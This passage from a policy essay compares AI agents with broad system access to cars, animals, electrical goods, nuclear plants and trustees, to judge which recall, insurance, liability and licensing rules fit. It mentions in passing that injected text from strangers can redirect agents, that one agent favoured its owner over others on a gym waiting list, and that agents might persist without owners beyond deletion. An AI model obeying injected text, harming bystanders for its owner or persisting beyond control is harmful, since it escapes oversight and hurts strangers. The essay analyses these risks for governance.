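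Some owners will turn the protection off because it gets in their way, as the complaints about OpenClaw's tighter workspace restrictions suggest. In a company, it makes sense to require a licensed engineer's signature only for turning it off, so that most agents can run on the default settings without one. At home, a clear warning and a few extra steps are probably the most anyone can enforce.

Professional standards would address only part of the risk from agents with broad access. They are most useful in organisations that need such agents and have someone outside the project who can refuse to let them run. For everyone else, safety depends more on the people who choose the default settings, which are technical rather than professional standards. At OpenClaw, those people include volunteers who hold no licence and whom no professional body can discipline.

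## What other technologies teach, and where the comparisons fail

People on both sides of the dispute borrow rules from older technologies. Gary Marcus compares agents to cars with defective brakes, and David Robinson, formerly of OpenAI, wants AI laboratories to work like nuclear power stations. Each comparison implies a rule, such as a recall or a licence, which suits agents only if they share the features that made it work for the older technology.

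### What an analogy has to match

An argument from analogy starts with two things that are alike in some known respects and concludes that a further feature of one plausibly belongs to the other too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). For example, cars and agents are both products that can hurt strangers, and recalls make cars safer, so recalls might make agents safer.

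Which similarities two things share matters more than how many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that a legal analogy depends on the reason for the earlier decision. For example, a knife is like a gun in a case about weapons and like a teaspoon in a case about cutlery.

In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a manufacturer owed a duty of care to a woman who fell ill because of a dead snail in her ginger beer. She had no chance to examine the contents first. Judges extended the principle to a firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse, but not to the maker of a defective crane, because the injured workman could examine it and knew about the defects. Courts could treat an agent like the ginger beer or like the crane. A household can't inspect a model to learn how it will react to tomorrow's email, but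 OpenClaw's security page warns that strangers' messages are dangerous.

Five features explain most of the rules that people want to borrow:

- who controls the thing when it does harm, because that party can take precautions;
- whether all units share the defect, because a regulator can then correct the design once instead of pursuing each owner;
- whether strangers bear the harm, because they had no chance to refuse the risk;
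- whether anyone can trace the source, because a victim can't sue an unknown party;
- whether anyone can call the units back, because a mistaken approval is otherwise hard to undo.

Agents with broad system access are an awkward case. The provider, the framework developer and the deployer share control. Every copy of a model has the same vulnerability to injected instructions, but permissions differ from one computer to the next. Strangers bear some of the harm, and they may never find out whose agent caused it. A provider can switch off a model it hosts, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded.

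### Cars

Marcus is referring to car recalls, which came late in the car's history. A car first killed a pedestrian in the United States in 1899, but Congress didn't pass a general law on vehicle safety until 1966, when about 50,000 people a year were dying on the roads. The law required manufacturers to tell owners about safety defects, and since 1974 they have also had to fix the defects for free.

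Traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from about 5.5 in 1966 to about 1.3 in 2023, but recalls probably account for little of that. Seat belts, safer roads, stricter drink-driving laws and better emergency care all helped. Federal researchers investigated a sample of crashes between 2005 and 2007 and traced the last failure before the crash to the vehicle in only about 2% of them.

Defective brakes are an ideal case for a recall because the manufacturer chose the part, every car of that model has it, serial numbers identify the cars, and mechanics know how to replace it. Nobody knows how to remove a language model's weakness for injected instructions, so a recall of agents could only add limits around the model, such as a sandbox that is on by default.

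Marcus also asks for more than a car recall usually delivers. American dealers may not sell a recalled new car until they have fixed the defect, but most owners keep driving theirs in the meantime, and perhaps a quarter or more never get the repair. Regulators and manufacturers reserve warnings to stop driving for the most dangerous cases. An agent recall that worked the same way would stop new installations of an unsafe version and require a safer one, but existing agents would keep running.

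Software makes repairs easier to deliver. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States over their driver-assistance system and sent most of them the fix as a software update. Four months later, the safety regulator began investigating whether the fix was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing. An update from OpenClaw's developers would miss many copies, because thousands of people have made their own versions of the code. And while few drivers would disable their brakes, an owner who finds a sandbox inconvenient can turn it off.

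Cars also come with rules for the people who use them. A car first killed a pedestrian in Britain in 1896, and since 1904 drivers there have needed a licence and cars a number plate. At first, applicants only had to pay for the licence. Insurance against injuring other people became compulsory in 1931, and new drivers have had to pass a test since 1935. Road deaths fell by about 11% that year, from 7,343 in 1934, but a speed limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas also began in 1935, so nobody can say how much the test contributed.

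A driving test makes sense because the driver controls the car from moment to moment. A deployer makes the important decisions earlier, when choosing an agent's permissions, and may be asleep when the agent does damage. A test for deployers would therefore need to cover what an agent should and shouldn't have access to. Even a deployer who passed could not stop a model from following instructions in text written by a stranger, a weakness that human drivers don't share.

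Compulsory motor insurance is a better model for agents that can hurt strangers. Pedestrians can't choose which driver hits them, and the driver may have no money. Number plates help victims find the driver. Since 1946, an organisation funded by British motor insurers has compensated victims of uninsured drivers, and it later took on hit-and-run cases. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) proposes a fund for harm from AI. Such a fund would probably have to pay a larger share of claims than the motor insurers' organisation does, because agents have no equivalent of number plates to help victims find who is responsible.

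Insurance may compensate victims without making anyone more careful. In a 2004 study of American states, the economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that compulsory insurance reduced the number of uninsured drivers but increased traffic deaths, apparently because insured drivers took less care. An insurer could reduce this effect for AI agents by requiring policyholders to run them in a sandbox.

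Car insurance also relies on crashes being largely independent. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 agents, each with a 1% yearly chance of causing a $400,000 loss. It expects 100 claims a year, or $40 million. If the losses are independent, it will rarely face more than about 130 claims. But if all the agents run on the same model and a faulty update makes each of them cause that loss, the insurer owes $4 billion. Compulsory insurance for agents would therefore need a limit on such losses or a government willing to cover them.

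### Wild and tame animals

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) warns of an "analogy trap" in AI policy. It objects to policies that treat AI as an instrument, because nobody can fully predict what AI systems do or attribute their actions to a single person. This objection is weaker against a comparison with animals, which also act without orders, because courts have long had ways to decide who is liable for the damage animals do.

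Britain's Animals Act 1971 keeps the common law's distinction between wild and tame animals. Keepers of dangerous species are strictly liable, while keepers of dogs and horses are strictly liable mainly for dangerous traits they know about. Civil-law countries also hold keepers of animals and motor vehicles liable without fault. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* explains that strict liability assumes someone has created a source of danger and can control it. A tiger's keeper can't control what the tiger wants, but can choose a strong cage. A deployer is in much the same position, because it can't guarantee what the model will do but can limit the model's access.

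The rule for dangerous species applies even when a third party triggers the harm. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a circus elephant, which knocked down a booth and injured a performer. The circus had to pay, even though the elephant was tame and the dog belonged to someone else. By analogy, the deployer of an agent with broad access would have to pay for harm triggered by a stranger's email, and could then try to recover the money from the stranger. This supports strict liability for deployers, at least when the victim is an outsider.

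The comparison with tame animals raises the question of what a deployer knows. People sometimes say that the law allows a dog one free bite, because its owner may not know it is dangerous until it has bitten someone. Copies of a model share tendencies in a way that dogs don't, so a published incident involving one copy can warn everyone who runs the others. But the warning becomes less useful when the provider updates the model, and it may not apply to a copy with much narrower permissions.

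In law, an animal's category matters more than the individual animal, which is why the tame elephant counted as dangerous. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) similarly observes that accountability depends on an animal's classification, not its capability. Classification works badly if legislators choose the wrong category. In May 1991, a pit bull terrier seriously injured a six-year-old girl in Bradford, and two months later Parliament passed a law banning pit bulls and three other types of dog. Yet hospital admissions for dog bites in England rose from about 6 per 100,000 people in 1998 to 15 in 2018. The rate might have risen further without the ban, but the ban did not cover most dogs that bite.

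Banning a particular model has the same weakness. The American order of June 2026 stopped two Anthropic models, while agents running on other models kept all their permissions. A category based on access would match the danger more closely, although owners can change that access quickly.

The comparison also fails when an agent has many copies or no owner. An escaped tiger is in one place, and the authorities can catch or kill it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* compares agents that outlive their owners to feral animals. Some countries protect feral horses and cull feral pigs, but feral animals can still be killed as a last resort. That option doesn't exist for an agent that runs on a system designed so that nobody can alter or delete what it holds. Strict liability doesn't help either, because an agent without an owner has no keeper to pay damages.

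### Electrical goods

Electricity became safer partly because insurers had to pay for the fires it caused. Thomas Edison's company began supplying part of Manhattan with electricity in 1882. In 1893, insurers sent an engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair. The following year, with their support, he opened a testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, whose UL mark still appears on American appliances. By 1895, the country had five competing wiring codes. In 1897, fifteen years after Edison's service began, insurers, engineers and architects agreed on a single National Electrical Code.

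The electrical code's early effect is hard to measure because materials and workmanship were also improving. The code gained force as cities adopted it into law and inspectors checked buildings against it. Many power companies won't connect a building that has failed its inspection. Model providers could similarly refuse to serve agent frameworks that leave the sandbox off by default, although agents running on downloaded models wouldn't be covered.

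Electrical goods resemble agents in several ways. Ordinary households use them without understanding them, every unit of a product may have the same defect, and a fire can spread to the neighbours. The history supports having an independent laboratory approve products before sale and setting technical standards for the surroundings where people use them. It also supports some competence rules. Many places require an electrician's licence for wiring, much as they require licensed engineers for large buildings, but people don't need a licence to use household appliances.

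A fuse or circuit breaker helps make a toaster safe to use at home. It cuts off the current when a fault draws too much, whichever appliance is to blame, so the electrician doesn't have to trust every appliance. A mail token that doesn't permit deletion works in much the same way. The similarity ends when a harmful action looks the same as a useful one. A breaker only has to measure current, but a program that checks an agent's outgoing messages may have to decide whether a sentence contains a secret, and the tests of DelegateGuard showed how much legitimate work such a check can block.

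Certification suits a toaster better than an agent because an agent's software keeps changing after release. An update can also break a product that worked the day before. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A laboratory could certify a framework's default settings, but it would have to repeat its tests for important updates. The certificate would also be little evidence that a copy is safe once its owner has added a dozen skills and connected it to a bank account.

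Insurers in the 1890s could also see fires and count the resulting claims. Most losses caused by agents are harder to see, so insurers today have less reason to pay for a laboratory until they start receiving large claims.

### Nuclear power

Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He wrote that the company had thrived by trial and error, an approach he thinks no longer works. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him on how to make complex systems safe: "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers.

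Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that Robinson wants several layers of safeguards and careful planning, as in aviation and nuclear power, so that one human error can't lead to disaster. The July intrusion at Hugging Face fits his argument, because OpenAI relied on a sandbox and its staff dismissed an alarm that could have been a second layer.

His comparison concerns how operators run their plants. Others have borrowed the legal rules around nuclear power, which include licensing and an unusual form of liability. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. The works on domestic safety were fairly optimistic about adapting its methods, such as making developers demonstrate that certain risks stay below a preset limit.

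Unlike the rules for cars, much of American nuclear law came before any serious accident at a commercial plant. Congress opened the industry to private companies in 1954, under a licensing system. Companies still hesitated to build reactors, because an accident could cost more than they or their insurers could pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 therefore capped their liability. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the cap was the maximum insurance available to the industry. Private insurers offered $60 million, and the government added up to $500 million. A government study that year estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion in property damage, so the combined $560 million would have covered 8%.

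European countries share the cost of a nuclear accident in layers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how the Paris Convention provides at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member countries together, or at least €1.5 billion in total. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, where the operator's liability has no cap, has exceeded ¥10 trillion, or tens of billions of euros.

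In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes a similar system for the developers of the most advanced models. They would be strictly liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, and nobody else would be liable to the victims. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to carry insurance. Trout argues that victims lose little under a cap, because a bankrupt company can't pay anyway, and that the cap keeps premiums affordable. Insurance would also correct for developers' optimism, since the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the risks.

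The proposal suits a laboratory's hacking test, because the laboratory both develops and operates the model, but it suits an ordinary deployment less well. Nuclear law places liability on whoever runs the reactor, and the nearest equivalent for a bookkeeping agent is the firm using it, not the model's developer. If only the developer were liable, the firm would have less reason to buy a sandbox. Trout limits the scheme to catastrophes, so it would not cover a deleted archive, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over which AI incidents would qualify for such insurance.

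Trout also describes how the industry came to inspect itself. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American utilities took nine months to set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares lessons from failures. It once got two senior executives dismissed by sending the warnings they had ignored to their company's board and the regulator. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the end of the 1990s, though regulators had also tightened their rules.

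Trout attributes the institute's success partly to the constant threat of government action. AI companies face a weaker threat. In the autumn of 2026, executives told the White House that they would adopt internal controls and bring in outside analysts, but President Trump strongly opposes regulating AI, according to Japan Today. The June order against Anthropic's models showed that his administration can still act abruptly, but that is different from a regulator visiting every year.

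The regulator also has to be independent. Until 1975, the same American agency promoted nuclear power and regulated it. According to Just Security, Congress replaced it with a separate safety regulator because many people saw the dual role as a conflict of interest. A laboratory that decides for itself when a hacking test may resume has a similar conflict.

Supporters and critics of strict rules both cite the history of nuclear power. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, cites Germany to warn against overreaction, because the country closed all 17 of its nuclear plants and became more dependent on Russian fossil fuels. The AI Now Institute's *power companies are using ai to build nuclear power plants* quotes Sofia Guerra, a supporter of nuclear energy, as saying that nuclear energy is safe because people spend a lot of time on licensing and on learning from what goes wrong. These views are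 compatible, since Germany gave up nuclear power permanently, while Guerra is defending the rules that let plants run.

The strongest lesson from nuclear power is therefore to require prior approval for a small number of dangerous sites, but this doesn't extend to every agent. A reactor is large, stays in one place and needs rare materials, whereas a released model spreads easily, as *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out. An inspector can check the sandbox around a laboratory's test, but not the laptops of a million hobbyists. Unlike a reactor, an agent can be redirected by a sentence on a web page, so even a laboratory inspection would have to cover the outside text that agents read.

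### Trustees

A trustee controls property for someone else's benefit. In Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* (2026), Winston Ma, who teaches law at New York University, compares OpenClaw agents to trustees because both have standing authority and use their own judgement. Trustees must also be loyal to their beneficiaries, who may never have authorised the arrangement. Similarly, a parent's agent may handle a child's school records without the child's agreement.

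English courts developed strict duties to match this power. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease himself. Nobody proved that he acted dishonestly, and the child could not have had the lease anyway. The Lord Chancellor still made him hold it for the child and hand over the profits, because trustees might neglect a beneficiary's interests if they could benefit from doing so. The rule has lasted three centuries, but its effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the thefts it has prevented.

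Ma himself explains why an agent can't be a trustee. It isn't a legal person, it can't own assets, and its duty of loyalty is only an instruction in its prompt. A human trustee, like an employee, can also fear losing money or a career. The duties would therefore have to fall on the people and companies behind the agent. For example, if a provider's shopping agent steered customers towards sellers that paid the provider a commission, the provider would have to disclose the arrangement or give the commission to the customer. The American bill that would require agents to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner" borrows from this tradition.

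The comparison supports liability for whoever has power over another person's accounts, and it gives some support to competence rules. British law expects more care from a professional trustee than from a relative who takes on the job as a favour. Kolt considers a similar rule under which agents built for a particular field would have to meet a higher standard than general-purpose ones. He warns that large companies might then avoid building specialised agents and leave them to firms with less money, which might build worse ones.

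Trust law is least useful for protecting strangers. A trustee owes loyalty to the beneficiary, and the agent that moved its owner up a gym's waiting list was arguably too loyal, at the expense of the other people waiting. The usual remedy also works badly for information. A court can order someone who received trust property as a gift to give it back, even if they knew nothing of the breach, but giving back a tax return doesn't undo the disclosure once strangers have read and copied it. Text written by a stranger can also change whom an agent obeys, even when no human trustee has been disloyal.

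### The comparisons side by side

The table applies the five features to each technology, with agents in the last row.

| | Who controls it? | Do all units share the defect? | Do strangers bear the harm? | Can victims trace the source? | Can anyone call it back? | Rule it best supports for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Driver; manufacturer for the design | Often, within one model | Yes | Usually, by number plate | Yes, though many owners ignore recalls | Recall of unsafe defaults; compulsory insurance |
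| Animals | Keeper, by confining it | By species; tame animals vary | Yes | Usually | Yes, by capture | Strict liability for deployers |
| Electrical goods | User; manufacturer and electrician for safety | Often, within one product | Sometimes, when fire spreads | Usually | Partly | Approval of products and default settings |
| Nuclear power | Licensed operator | Sometimes, within one design | Yes | Yes | Operator can shut it down, but not recover a release | Prior approval of dangerous tests; insured liability |
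| Trustees | Trustee | No | Rarely; beneficiaries do | Usually, from accounts | A court can replace the trustee | Liability for misusing access; higher standards for professionals |
| Agents with broad access | Provider, framework developer and deployer | The model's weakness, yes; permissions, no | Often | Often not | Hosted models, yes; downloaded copies, no | Depends on the deployment |
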